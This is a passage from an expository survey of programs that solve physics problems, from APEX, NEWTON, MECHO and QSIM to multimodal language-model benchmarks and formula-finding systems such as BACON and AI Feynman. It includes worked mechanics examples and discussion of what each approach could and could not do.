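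One of their examples is to find the speed at which a car will stay on a circular racetrack without friction, given a radius of 60 metres and a banking of 30 degrees. APEX views the track both as an incline and as a circle. The incline gives the direction of the road's push on the car. The vertical part of that push balances the car's weight mg, which makes the horizontal part mg tan 30°. The circle gives the horizontal force that the car needs to keep turning, mv²/r. Setting the two equal gives v = √(gr tan 30°), or about 18.4 metres per second. APEX needs both views because the slope appears only in the first and the radius only in the second.

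Several objects can also share a view. In another problem, two small carts joined by a string over a pulley must stay still relative to a large cart that somebody is pushing. APEX treats the carts, string and pulley as one point mass to relate the push to the acceleration. To find the acceleration, a solver has to treat the small carts as separate objects.

APEX could represent the choice of idealisation, but making the choice remained hard. Either a person or a small set of rules selected the views, and Kook and Novak tested the system on only five problems. They wrote most of the input by hand, in the form that a language-reading program would have produced. They also noted that the method would not suit fields that vary over space or time, since it needs separate objects that interact.

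### Reading a figure with the text

Many textbook problems include a figure that contains part of the information. BEATRIX, which William Bulko developed with Novak, combined the text with the figure. Its main task was to work out which words and lines refer to the same thing. A line in a figure may be the edge of a block, a boundary that two objects share, or a cable. BEATRIX narrowed the options using the text, since an object mentioned there will probably appear in the figure, and common sense, such as the rule that something must hold up each object. If two lines were tangent to the same circle, BEATRIX inferred a pulley with a single rope running over it.

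A person redrew the printed figure on a screen using lines, circles and rectangles, and BEATRIX received the coordinates of these shapes. Novak and Bulko thought it was not worthwhile to copy human perception directly, because computers were slow at it.

People use figures even though a careful description can contain the same facts. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, explain why by distinguishing two kinds of equivalence. Two representations are informationally equivalent if we can infer everything in each from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, the inferences that are quick and easy in one are also quick and easy in the other. A diagram and a text can therefore contain the same information but require very different amounts of work to use.

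The first example is a set of pulleys. A weight hangs from one end of a rope that passes over pulley A, and the other end helps hold up a second weight. Pulley A hangs from a second rope, which runs over pulley B, under pulley C and up to the ceiling. Pulley C also helps hold up the second weight. The task is to find how heavy the second weight must be for everything to stay at rest.

If the first weight is 1, the first rope has tension 1 on both sides of pulley A, so the second rope, which holds up that pulley, has tension 2. The second rope pulls up on both sides of pulley C with a total force of 4. Pulley C and the first rope together hold up the second weight, so it weighs 4 + 1 = 5.

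This is hard to follow in words. Larkin and Simon wrote the problem as a list of simple statements and counted how many a solver would have to check if it searched the list in order. The seven steps of the solution took 138 checks. They then filed the same statements by their location in the diagram. The next statement needed was nearly always at a neighbouring location, so the solver had almost nothing to search.

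The number 138 depends on the assumed order of search and does not measure how long people take. A computer with a good index could avoid much of the searching. Search is also only part of the difference. Drawing two parallel lines with a third crossing them creates eight angles that are missing from the verbal description, and a reader can recognise the equal ones at a glance.

Larkin and Simon added that a diagram helps only a solver who has rules for using it. They thought this might explain why some physics students refuse to draw diagrams. Their point also leaves open whether figures help or hinder a machine that has learned mostly from text.

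### Language models and physics figures

Newer multimodal language models accept images as well as text, so nobody has to redraw the figure for them. *SeePhys* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on 2,000 questions ranging from middle school to PhD qualifying exams. In 75% of the questions, the figure contained information needed for the answer. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 54.9% of all 2,000 questions correctly, and o4-mini answered 51.9%.

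On the questions that needed the figure, o4-mini scored 46.5% with it, 40.5% with a written description in its place, and 29.9% with neither. The last score is surprisingly high for questions that should be unanswerable without the figure. Textbook figures follow conventions, so a model may often be able to guess the missing figure from the wording. In a sample of o4-mini's solutions, Xiang and colleagues found misread graphs and symbols, but also modelling errors, such as a wrongly constructed circuit.

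These scores mix two abilities, since a model may fail at reading the figure or at doing the physics. *SeePhys Pro* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates them by a method close to Larkin and Simon's. It has 1,000 problems in four versions with the same physics and answer. The first version is all text. The second moves the layout of the system, such as the wiring of a circuit, into a figure. The third also moves the quantities and labels there, and the fourth puts the whole problem, with handwritten text, into one image.

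| Percentage correct | All text | Layout in figure | Quantities in figure too | All in one image | Correct in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.4 | 64.1 | 55.8 | 53.0 | 32.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.0 | 67.0 | 56.5 | 46.5 | 33.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.0 | 72.0 | 66.5 | 66.5 | 47.0 |
| High-school students | 54.0 | 58.5 | 59.5 | 56.0 | 49.0 |

The results for Claude, Gemini and the 100 Chinese students come from a subset of 200 problems. All three models beat the students on the text version, but the students did slightly better when the problem had a figure, as Larkin and Simon's account would predict for people trained to use figures. Across fifteen models, moving the layout into the figure lowered scores by an average of 3.0 percentage points, and moving the quantities lowered them by another 7.4. The models often recognised the circuit but attached a correctly read voltage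 or resistance to the wrong part of it, which is a local failure of grounding.

Some of the inconsistency is unrelated to vision. When the layout moved into the figure, Gemini's overall score rose by a point, but it failed 11% of the problems it had solved as text and solved others it had failed. A model that solves the same problem on some attempts and fails on others will show such changes even if it reads figures perfectly.

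Training on problems with figures does not necessarily teach a model to use them. Xiang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, by rewarding correct final answers to physics questions that needed their figures. Its score on the all-image version rose from 6.4% to 10.8%. When they replaced every training image with a black rectangle, it scored 13.0%. The model had improved at physics in general, or at exploiting patterns in the wording, and the training rewarded correct answers whether or not the model had read the figure.

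Kwak, Jo and colleagues entered a 2026 competition on these problems and got better results by turning figures back into text (*Multi-Agent Debate and Visual Information Extraction for SeePhys Pro*, 2026). One model rewrote each figure as SVG, a text format that describes a drawing through its lines, shapes, labels and coordinates. A person had to supply a similar description to BEATRIX by hand. Three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) then solved the problem separately, and the system chose the majority answer.

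The score rose from 64.3% for a single model to 80.2% on the public problems. On a larger private set, which decided the competition, the system scored 74.3% and won. Rewriting the figure helped most when the whole problem was an image, and made almost no difference when the figure only repeated the text. On photographs, neither the rewriting nor the extra models measurably improved the score.

AI models identify the parts of a figure more reliably than the connections between them. In a Feynman diagram, lines stand for particles and the points where lines meet stand for interactions. Fixed rules translate each diagram into an algebraic expression. *FeynmanBench* (Wang, Xiao and Xu, 2026) tested 19 models on more than 2,000 tasks using these diagrams. The models identified lines and meeting points correctly in 70–95% of cases, but they reconstructed the pattern of connections in only 13–17%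 and almost never derived the full expression.

*Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about the leading models of late 2025. It tested them on undergraduate questions that can't be answered without the figure, including some with Feynman diagrams. Both results may be right, because undergraduate courses use a few standard diagrams that probably appear often in the models' training data, whereas Wang and colleagues generated theirs automatically.

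Drawing a figure is a separate skill from reading one. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 15,246 Chinese school and university questions with 19,850 images for *OmniPhys*, and also asked models to draw physics diagrams. Drawing was one of the models' clearest weaknesses, along with complex reasoning. ISAAC could draw the ladder, rope and man in 1975 because it had already calculated where each of them was and where they touched.

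## NEWTON: reasoning about motion before calculating

Nothing moves in ISAAC's statics problems, so one picture is enough for the whole solution. When an object moves, the forces on it can change, and a solver has to know roughly what will happen before it can choose the equations. NEWTON, a program Johan de Kleer wrote at MIT between 1975 and 1977, made this rough prediction before calculating. It handled problems about a small block sliding on a track, like a roller coaster seen from the side.

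*Multiple Representations of Knowledge in a Mechanics Problem-Solver* (de Kleer, 1977) reports that many problem-solving programs of the time could solve hard problems but, oddly, failed on easier versions of the same ones. A person asked whether a marble will stay put on a bare slope does not write an equation. De Kleer therefore wanted a program that could answer such questions directly and use equations only when it had to.

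### A tree of possible motions

In one of his problems, a block starts from rest at the top of a dip in a frictionless track. The track curves down to a lowest point, then up the other side, and ends in a straight upward slope. Will the block reach the far end?

NEWTON received the track as three pieces, each described by whether it slopes up or down and which way it curves. It had eleven rules about what a block can do next on a piece of a given shape. For example, a block moving up a slope may keep sliding up, or stop and slide back. NEWTON applied the rules repeatedly to build a tree of everything that could happen, a process de Kleer called envisioning.

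For this track, the block must slide down to the lowest point and start up the other side. It may then turn back on the curve or go on to the straight slope, where it may turn back or reach the end and fall off. If it turns back in either place, it may swing back and forth around the lowest point or fall off the end where it started. Truxaw (1987), in *Computational Models of Physics Problem Solving*, counts five endings, two with the block swinging and three with it falling off. He also points out that the tree alone is enough to answer some questions. For example, the block cannot come to rest and stay at the foot of the straight slope, because no branch ends that way.

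The tree cannot show whether the block reaches the far end, because that depends on heights. NEWTON therefore calculated the speed at each fork. Suppose the block starts 3 metres above the lowest point and the straight slope begins 1 metre above it. Conservation of energy gives v² = 2g × (3 − 1), or about 39 m²/s², so the block reaches the slope. If the slope then rises another 1.5 metres, v² at the end is 9.8 and the block arrives at 3.1 metres per second. If the slope rises another 2.5 metres, v² is −9.8. No real speed has a negative square, so NEWTON ruled out the block reaching the end.

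NEWTON kept its formulas in groups that de Kleer called frames. The frame for motion with constant acceleration held three equations linking starting speed, final speed, acceleration, distance and time. If we want the final speed but don't know the time, only v₂² = v₁² + 2ad works, because the other two equations contain the time.

This is a roundabout way to solve the problem. Jill Larkin, who studied how experts solve physics problems, argued in 1983 that a physicist would compare the energy at the start with the energy at the end and ignore the track in between. In the first case above, the block starts at 3 metres and has to reach 2.5, so it arrives. NEWTON followed the block along the track event by event because its picture held only visible things, such as blocks and slopes. It calculated energy at a fork. Its rules were so local that the tree even included the block falling off the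 end where it started. Energy conservation forbids this, since a block released from rest returns to its starting height with no speed left.

### MECHO's four tests

Alan Bundy and his colleagues at Edinburgh gave de Kleer's three roller-coaster problems to their more general mechanics program, MECHO, to find out where it would need extending. In *Will it Reach the Top?*, Bundy (1978) found the problems too hard to describe in prose without a diagram, so he typed them in as symbols, much as de Kleer had. People had therefore reduced the block to a point, removed the friction and cut the track into pieces before either program started.

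MECHO worked backwards from the question. To show that the block reaches the far end, it tried to show that the block travels along each piece in turn. For each piece it ran four tests:

- Will the block get started?
- Will it run out of steam and stop?
- Will it go too fast and fly off?
- Will it fall off?

Often the shape of the track alone gives the answer. A block on top of a track cannot fall off it, and it cannot fly off a piece that has no outward bulge. When the shape was not enough, MECHO stored a condition, such as "the speed here must be a real number", and went on. At the end it found equations for the unknown quantities in the stored conditions and checked all the conditions together.

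MECHO therefore built only the branch of the tree that the question was about. Bundy acknowledged that NEWTON's full tree is better for open questions such as "what happens next?" He found no difference between de Kleer's frames and his own general method as ways of choosing equations, except that NEWTON seemed to have trouble with simultaneous equations.

The approach allowed MECHO to reason from a false assumption. In the dome problem, somebody nudges a block off the top of a smooth hemisphere, and the task is to find where it leaves the surface. MECHO tried to show that the block slides all the way to the ground and collected the conditions for that. The block leaves the dome where one of these conditions first fails, after descending a third of the radius.

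### The loop-the-loop

In the remaining problem, the block slides down from height h and has to travel round the inside of a vertical circular loop, whose radius R is taken to be 2 metres. The task is to find the smallest h that lets the block complete the loop.

The top of the loop is 2R, or 4 metres, above the bottom. Conservation of energy gives the block's speed there as v² = 2g(h − 2R), so v² is zero or more when h is at least 4 metres. A start at 4 metres meets this condition but is too low, because the block would have to arrive at the top upside down, with no speed and nothing to hold it up.

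An object moving in a circle needs a force of mv²/R towards the centre. At the top of the loop the centre is straight below, and two forces act in that direction, gravity and the push N of the track:

mg + N = mv²/R.

The track can push the block but cannot pull it, so N cannot be negative. Hence v² must be at least gR, which is 19.6 here, or a speed of 4.4 metres per second. Putting this into the energy equation gives 2g(h − 2R) ≥ gR, and so

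h ≥ 2.5R = 5 metres.

A block released from 4 metres comes off the track 3.3 metres up, before it reaches the top. We find this height by applying the same condition all the way round instead of only at the top.

The algebra in the first answer is correct, and energy is conserved, but the answer ignores that the block is only resting against the track. In MECHO's terms, 4 metres is enough to pass the test for running out of speed, but the block needs 5 metres to pass the test for falling off.

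If we thread the block on a wire like a bead, the wire can pull as well as push, and 4 metres becomes the right limit (strictly, the bead needs slightly more). Bundy pointed out that MECHO would need only one more rule to handle this, a rule saying that a threaded ring does not fall off. If we instead replace the block with a small solid ball that rolls without slipping, some of the energy goes into spin, and the limit rises to 2.7R, or 5.4 metres. All of these solutions use conservation of energy and the same loop, but the picture determines which other equations apply, and a person has to supply the picture each time.

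### Writing down common sense

NEWTON could reason only about blocks and tracks. In "The Naive Physics Manifesto", written in the late 1970s, Patrick Hayes proposed a much larger project, in which researchers would write down, as axioms in formal logic, what people know about the everyday physical world, including objects, space, movement, substances and time. He thought that small demonstrations taught little, because everyday concepts depend on one another and a theory of a few of them would always be too thin.

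Hayes began with liquids, which are hard to describe in logic because a logical theory has to refer to individual objects, and water does not stay in separate pieces. If we pour two glasses of water into a jug, we can no longer pick out the two original pieces. Hayes therefore identified a body of liquid by the place that contains it, so a lake is the same lake from year to year although its water changes. He classified liquid by whether it is still or moving, whether it is in bulk or finely divided like mist, and whether it lies on a surface, sits in a container or has no support. He also introduced "histories", which are pieces of space with a beginning and an end in time. If we pour water on a table, the film spreading over the top is one history, and the water falling from the edge to the floor is another.

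Writing axioms that capture an intended meaning is harder than it looks. In *Qualitative Reasoning About Space and Motion*, Forbus reports Hayes's observation that the axioms for the geometry of blocks in programs that planned how to stack toy blocks are also true of pairs of whole numbers, where one number counts the blocks underneath and the other gives a position on the table. Nothing in the axioms required blocks to have a shape or take up room. This is another case of Harnad's problem, because the symbols were consistent with each other but described something other than blocks equally well.

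Kenneth Forbus concluded that relations such as "left of" are too weak for reasoning about space. His program FROB, which reasoned about bouncing balls, used a diagram with numerical coordinates and built its qualitative descriptions on top of that. This reliance on numbers was a drawback in one test, where a ball bounced higher the second time than the first. FROB could reject this only after a user gave it a value for the ball's bounciness and an exact final height. People reject it at once because a ball cannot gain energy by bouncing, and Forbus suggested adding that as a rule.

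### McDermott's objection

Hayes had advised researchers to write the axioms first and the programs later. Drew McDermott, who had himself worked on logical theories of common sense, attacked this advice in "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987). He argued that it makes sense only if most everyday reasoning is deduction, because then logic alone settles what follows from the axioms. But a great deal of reasoning, including finding explanations and making plans, goes beyond what the facts strictly imply. If we find a puddle under a kettle, we may conclude that the kettle leaks, even though somebody may have spilled a glass. McDermott thought that nobody can tell whether the axioms are the right ones without a program that uses them.

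The journal *Computational Intelligence* printed the essay with replies from other researchers, including Hayes. One standard defence of logic is that axioms can be useful for more than deduction from known facts. "The kettle leaks", together with what we know about water, implies a puddle, so a program that observes a puddle can look for hypotheses that would imply it. But logic alone does not determine whether the program should choose the leak or the spilled glass. Another defence is that axioms have a definite meaning, which people can examine before any program exists. Hayes found the flaw in the block axioms this way, by noticing that they were also true of other things.

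MECHO partly supports both sides. Bundy wrote it in Prolog, a programming language whose programs are sets of logical rules, and its four tests read much like axioms. But he also had to change how Prolog searches, adding traps for hopeless goals and tests for when to stop a search early, and these additions contain no knowledge about blocks or tracks.

### Processes and signs

The work that followed NEWTON most directly did produce programs. Forbus (1993) recalls that de Kleer got him interested in the subject when he was an undergraduate at MIT. His thesis, *Qualitative Process Theory* (Forbus, 1984), made processes the cause of all change. Heat flow, for example, occurs between two things in contact at different temperatures and moves heat from the hotter to the colder. We can work out without numbers that heat flow will raise the temperature of a pan of water on a hot stove until it reaches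 the boiling point, when a second process, boiling, begins and the amount of water starts to fall.

When the pan also loses heat to the room, the stove pushes the temperature up while the heat loss pushes it down. If the stove supplies 1,000 watts and the pan loses 300, the water warms. If those numbers are reversed, it cools, and if they are equal, its temperature stays the same. A program that has only the signs of the two effects, one plus and one minus, can't distinguish these cases, so it has to allow all three results.

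Benjamin Kuipers built QSIM, a general program for this kind of reasoning, and proved what it could and could not do. *Qualitative Simulation* (Kuipers, 1986) describes each quantity by where it lies relative to a few landmark values, such as zero or the boiling point, and by whether it is rising, falling or steady. The model of a system is a list of constraints. Some are exact, such as velocity being the rate of change of height. Others specify only that one quantity rises whenever another does.

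Kuipers illustrates a single step with a ball thrown upwards. While the ball is rising, its velocity is positive but shrinking. Next, the velocity may reach zero or stay positive, and the height may keep rising or level off, which makes four combinations.

| Velocity | Height | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches zero | Still rising | Impossible, since a rising ball has a positive velocity |
| Still positive | Levels off | Impossible, for the same reason |
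| Still positive | Still rising | No change, so not a new state |
| Reaches zero | Levels off | The only possible next state |

QSIM then names the ball's highest point and adds it to the landmarks. At each step, it lists every change that continuity allows and deletes those that break a constraint. Kuipers proved that every solution of every equation that fits the model appears somewhere in QSIM's tree, because these deletions never remove a real behaviour.

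He also proved that the tree may contain behaviours that cannot happen. His example is a block sliding on a frictionless surface at the end of a spring. Total energy is constant, so every swing must be the same size. But QSIM cannot determine whether the block returns through the middle faster than before, slower, or at the same speed, so the tree divides into three. Knowing only the signs of the energy changes would not settle this. As the block approaches the middle, its energy of motion rises and the spring's energy falls, and the sum of a positive and a negative change could be positive, negative or zero. The same ambiguity recurs on each swing, so the tree includes a spring whose swings grow, then shrink, then grow again without any outside force.

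### Predictions that no program can remove

Researchers found more such errors over the following years. *Causes of Ineradicable Spurious Predictions in Qualitative Simulation* (Yılmaz and Say, 2006) describes several, including one that Peter Struss pointed out in 1990. If a model contains the constraint A + Z = A, ordinary algebra gives Z = 0. But when A is positive, a positive Z also passes the sign test, because the sum of two positive numbers is positive, and so does a negative Z, because the sum of a positive and a negative number can be positive.

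For a while, finding an impossible behaviour among QSIM's predictions also led to a way of removing it. Somebody had to prove that the behaviour was impossible, and the proof could usually be turned into a new filter. A filter based on kinetic energy, for example, removed the impossible spring behaviours. It was natural to hope that enough filters would make QSIM complete, meaning that everything it predicted could really happen, while keeping it sound, meaning that it never missed a real behaviour.

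In 2003 Cem Say and Levent Akın proved that no program can be both sound and complete if it accepts the same models as QSIM and describes behaviours in the same terms. They used Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a procedure to decide whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such procedure exists. Say and Akın showed how to turn any of these equations into QSIM models that have a possible behaviour only if the equation has a solution. A sound and complete simulator would print a behaviour if there is a solution and report an inconsistency if there is none, so it would solve Hilbert's problem, which is impossible. A program that must never miss a real behaviour therefore has to keep every prediction it cannot rule out, and some of those predictions will be false.

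The proof relies on QSIM letting quantities start anywhere between zero and infinity, and letting a model switch to new constraints when a quantity reaches a limit. These features, together with limits at infinity, let Say and Akın define π and the sine function. Sines help to pick out whole numbers, because the sine of πx is zero exactly when x is whole. The result might not hold for a simulator with a more limited language, so Yılmaz and Say looked for one. They found that the result still holds for a language with only addition and constants if models can switch constraints. If models cannot switch, it holds for a language with addition, constants, multiplication and rates of change. Taşdemir and Say showed in *Provably Spurious Qualitative Simulation Predictions That Just Won't Go Away* that no single sound simulator can remove all the impossible predictions, even counting only those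 that can be proved impossible.

Qualitative simulation is still useful. If an engineer simulates a design and no branch contains an explosion, the design will not explode, provided the model is right. If a branch does contain an explosion, the engineer learns less, because that branch may be one of the false ones. For many questions, the lack of numbers is a larger problem. Berleant and Kuipers (1997) give the example of a rocket fired straight up. Qualitative simulation cannot determine whether it escapes or falls back, because either can happen, depending on the launch speed. They add whatever partial numerical information is available, much as NEWTON did at its forks.

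The critics Elisha Sacks and Jon Doyle thought the restricted language itself was the mistake and argued that programs should use the mathematics that experts use. Forbus (1991) replied that experts know a great deal about the physical world before their training begins, and that their professional skill rests on this everyday knowledge.

### Simulation in the head

Whether everyday knowledge consists of rules at all is a question for psychologists. In 2013 Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people judge physical situations by running approximate simulations in their heads, much as a video game calculates what its objects do. Such a simulation starts from a complete description of the scene and calculates what happens moment by moment. Because we see positions imprecisely, the mind would run it several times from slightly different starting points and judge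 by how often each outcome occurs.

A block rests on another, both 10 centimetres wide, and sticks out by 4 centimetres. It is stable because its centre is still over the lower block. If we misjudge the overhang with a standard deviation of about 2 centimetres, it will come out above 5 centimetres in about 31% of the runs, and the block will fall. The theory thus predicts that people will be unsure about this tower and surer about one with an overhang of 1 centimetre. Qualitative rules have no obvious way to produce such degrees of confidence.

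Battaglia and his colleagues showed people pictures of block towers and asked whether the towers would fall and in which direction. They also showed them tables carrying towers of red and green blocks and asked whether more red or green blocks would fall off if something struck the table at a given point. People's answers fitted a simulation that used Newton's laws with some uncertainty about where the blocks were.

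Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021), in *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning*, accept that people sometimes simulate but argue that simulation can explain only a small part of their reasoning. One objection is that people can reason without the information a simulation would need. Suppose an airline loses a locked suitcase and it turns up three days later in the wrong city, battered but still locked. We know that the shirt we packed is inside, even though we have no idea what happened on the journey and so could not simulate it. We can infer this from the rule that things in a closed container stay there, the kind of everyday knowledge Hayes wanted to formalize.

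Another objection is that someone must choose an idealisation before a physics engine can simulate anything. A weight on a string can be treated as a point on a circular path, but not if the string is slack, knotted or twisted. Davis and colleagues call this choice a complex piece of reasoning in its own right. Novak met the same difficulty in ISAAC, where a person could be modelled as a weight or a pivot.

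People's errors are also hard to explain by uncertainty about positions. When asked where a pendulum's bob will go if the string is cut in mid-swing, people are fairly good at placing a bucket to catch it but very bad at drawing its path. Many people misjudge simple balance beams, although a beam on a support is just a kind of tower. People also sometimes rate two events together as more likely than one of them alone. No set of simulations could produce that judgement, because every run in which both events happen is also a run in which each one happens.

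A defender of the simulation theory can reply that catching and drawing may use different parts of the mind, and that only the part used for catching has access to the simulation. That may be so, but Davis and colleagues object that the theory must then specify in advance which tasks use the simulation. Until it does, it makes no general prediction that an experiment could refute.

In an experiment by Kevin Smith and colleagues, who favour simulation, people watched a ball bouncing around a table and kept guessing whether it would reach a red or a green target first. Their guesses mostly matched the simulation model's, except on tables where the obstacles forced the ball to reach one target first whatever path it took. On those tables, people reached the answer well before the model did, presumably because they could see from the table's shape that only one outcome was possible. NEWTON would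 have handled both kinds of table much as people did, using the shape where that was enough and calculating where it was not.

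## BACON and AI Feynman: finding formulas in data

Novak and de Kleer wrote the laws of mechanics into ISAAC and NEWTON, and the programs applied them. A program can also start with numerical measurements and search for an explicit formula that fits them, a method called symbolic regression.

Johannes Kepler got access to the best planetary tables of his time in 1601 and searched them by hand for the shape of Mars's orbit. He made about 40 failed attempts over four years before he found that it is an ellipse. BACON, a program that Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and their colleagues developed from 1978, automated a simpler search of the same kind.

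### Three rules and three planets

Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, describe the rules of thumb, or heuristics, at the centre of BACON:

- If two quantities increase together, define their ratio and look at its values.
- If one increases as the other decreases, define their product and look at its values.
- If a quantity is nearly constant, propose that it always has that value.

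BACON treats each new ratio or product as if somebody had measured it, so the rules can apply to it again.

Kepler's third law relates a planet's average distance from the Sun, D, to its period, P, the time it takes to go around once. The first version of the program, BACON.1, looked for this law in data for three invented planets.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
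| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

D and P increase together, so BACON defines the ratio D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises while D/P falls, so BACON multiplies those two and gets D³/P². This equals 1 for every planet in the data, so BACON proposes that it is always 1.

A later version, BACON.4, could also introduce properties that nobody had measured. If we mix two liquids at different temperatures, the final temperature depends on their masses and on what the liquids are. The type of liquid is not a number, so BACON.4 gave each liquid a number that made the equations fit: 1.0 for water, 0.0332 for mercury and 0.456 for alcohol. Physicists call this number the specific heat. BACON.4 worked out the numbers from mixtures with water, and the same numbers also fitted mixtures with mercury,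 so they described the substances and not just one set of experiments.

### What people supplied

The search for Kepler's law was short for three reasons. The programmers had picked the two relevant quantities from everything an astronomer might record, the numbers were exact, and the law was a product of powers, the only kind of formula that multiplying and dividing can produce. Heeffer points out in *Models of Scientific Discovery* that the programmers wrote that the planets "were contrived to fit Kepler's law exactly". BACON.3 later used the real distances of six planets and allowed for some error. But instead of the periods, it was given a slope that already summarised each planet's motion, and Heeffer finds no table of such values in the book where Kepler published the law.

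Heeffer's other case is the law of refraction, which describes how light bends when it enters water. The sine of the angle in air divided by the sine of the angle in water is constant. BACON.4 received a table of sines, so it only had to try one ratio. Before Kepler, the available data were angles that the astronomer Ptolemy had published in the second century. For light entering water, the formula r = 0.825i − 0.0025i², where i is the angle in air and r the angle in water, fits all eight of Ptolemy's values exactly. Somebody, probably Ptolemy, had smoothed the values so that each step is half a degree smaller than the one before. A program working from the historical table would therefore have found the wrong law. Kepler noticed the same regularity in a later copy of the table and concluded that its author had adjusted the measurements.

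Simon had already conceded in *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987) that before anyone can fit a formula, they need data that a smooth formula could have produced. He compared this to a recipe for rabbit stew that begins with catching the rabbit. Perhaps as early as 1936, he himself came across figures showing that the nth most common word in a book occurs about 1/n times as often as the most common one, but he didn't find an explanation until 1954. Still, he regarded finding problems, data and instruments as further kinds of problem solving, which other programs could take on.

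Simon's evidence that the fitting step doesn't require genius came partly from human subjects. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* reports an experiment in which 14 students received the planets' distances and periods without being told what the numbers were. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came close, using heuristics similar to BACON's. In *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?*, Simon took this to show that people can repeat great discoveries from the same starting conditions as the discoverer.

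The students, though, started with two columns of relevant numbers, while Kepler had worked on the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations for seventeen years before he thought of comparing those two quantities in that way. Heeffer argues that Kepler reached his law by taking proportions from geometry and music and testing them against the data, which is closer to guessing and checking than to BACON's method. Downes, in *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery*, adds that a discovery also depends on collaborators and on acceptance by other scientists. The experiment is good evidence that the last step was ordinary problem solving, but Kepler probably spent most of the seventeen years on earlier steps.

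Langley and Zytkow listed other limits of BACON. It could not choose its next experiment based on earlier results, and it could not find the range over which a law holds. Zytkow's successor program, FAHRENHEIT, addressed both. In a simulated laboratory, it mixed 5 kg of mercury with 0.1 kg of water at 30 degrees and found a straight-line law for the final temperature. It then raised the mercury's starting temperature in steps that doubled in size until the law failed, and repeatedly halved the gap to find exactly where. The law held for mercury starting between −18 and 142 degrees. Outside that range, the mixture would reach the freezing or boiling point of water. FAHRENHEIT also found a law for the upper limit, which equals 160 minus 0.6 times the water's starting temperature.

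### Choosing between formulas that fit

Heeffer found another formula that passes exactly through BACON's three invented planets:

P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 6/10.

The three data points give no reason to prefer Kepler's law to this one. To compare the two on real planets, we can measure distances in units of the Earth's distance from the Sun and periods in years, which makes Kepler's constant 1.

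| Planet | Distance | Measured period | Kepler's law | Rival formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.24 | 0.24 | −0.02 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 1.98 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 11.7 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 29.6 |
| Uranus | 19.2 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 94.1 |
| Neptune | 30.1 | 164.8 | 164.9 | 207.8 |

An astronomer who knew only Jupiter and Saturn, and measured to within about 1%, could not tell the formulas apart. Outside the range of those two orbits, their predictions quickly diverge. The rival formula makes Neptune's year 26% too long and Mercury's year negative.

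New measurements are the best way to decide, but when they aren't available, physicists use other guides, such as simplicity. Heeffer calls the rival formula simpler, and it does avoid cubes, but it contains three adjustable numbers. A formula of the form aD² + bD + c can be made to pass through any three points with different distances, so the perfect fit is no evidence for it. Kepler's law has only one adjustable number, which can be set using one planet and then tested on the other two.

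Units are another guide. The three numbers in the rival formula have three different units (years, years per unit of distance, and years per unit of distance squared), and no known property of the solar system supplies their values. The constant in Kepler's law has units of distance cubed divided by time squared, the same as the gravitational constant multiplied by the Sun's mass. Those two quantities and D can be combined into a time in only one way, which makes D³/P² constant. This is the orbit problem that Bridgman could not solve by dimensional analysis until he added the gravitational constant, which Kepler did not know existed.

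A formula should also give sensible values at the extremes. As a planet's orbit shrinks towards the Sun, its period should approach zero, but the rival formula gives −0.6 years at zero distance.

These guides can mislead. The eighteenth-century Titius–Bode law is short and gives the planets' distances well as far as Uranus, but it puts Neptune at 38.8 times Earth's distance from the Sun instead of 30.1. Kepler's law has survived because Newton derived it from gravity. His derivation also corrected the law by showing that D³/P² depends slightly on the planet's mass and is about 0.1% larger for Jupiter than for a very light planet.

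### AI Feynman's divide and conquer

The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with length, so trying them all in order of length becomes impractical for a search beyond BACON's products and ratios. *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) makes the search manageable by using regularities that physics formulas tend to have. The program looks for these regularities in the data, and when it finds one, it reduces the problem to a smaller one and starts again.

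One of their examples is Newton's law of gravitation with the positions of both bodies written out:

F = Gm₁m₂ / [(x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)² + (z₂ − z₁)²].

The program receives a table of numbers for the force F and the nine variables, with their units. It recovers the formula in five steps.

1. **Dimensional analysis.** The program divides F by Gm₁²/x₁², which is also a force, and replaces the nine variables with six pure numbers: m₂/m₁ and the other five coordinates divided by x₁.
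2. **A neural network.** The later tests need the force at points that are not in the table, so the program trains a neural network to estimate it.
3. **Symmetry.** Adding the same amount to both y-coordinates leaves the estimated force unchanged, so only their difference matters. The same is true of the z-coordinates. Four variables remain: a = m₂/m₁, b = x₂/x₁, and the two differences, g and h.
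4. **Separability.** The program tests whether the function is a product of two parts with no variables in common. For a function f(x, y), it picks fixed values c and d and checks whether f(x, y) equals f(x, d) × f(c, y) / f(c, d). The test succeeds, and the function splits into a part that depends on a and a part that depends on b, g and h.
5. **Polynomial fit.** The first part is just a. The second is not a polynomial, but the program also tries simple transformations, and one divided by the second part is (b − 1)² + g² + h².

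Multiplying the parts together and restoring the original variables gives Newton's formula, after about 100 minutes of computing.

When no polynomial fits a piece, the program tries all short formulas in order of length. It chooses between those that fit by adding a penalty for the formula's position in the list to a penalty for its errors, and picking the lowest total. Doubling a formula's position adds one bit. With 100,000 rows of data, halving the error lowers the total by about 316 bits, so simplicity matters mainly when formulas fit almost equally well.

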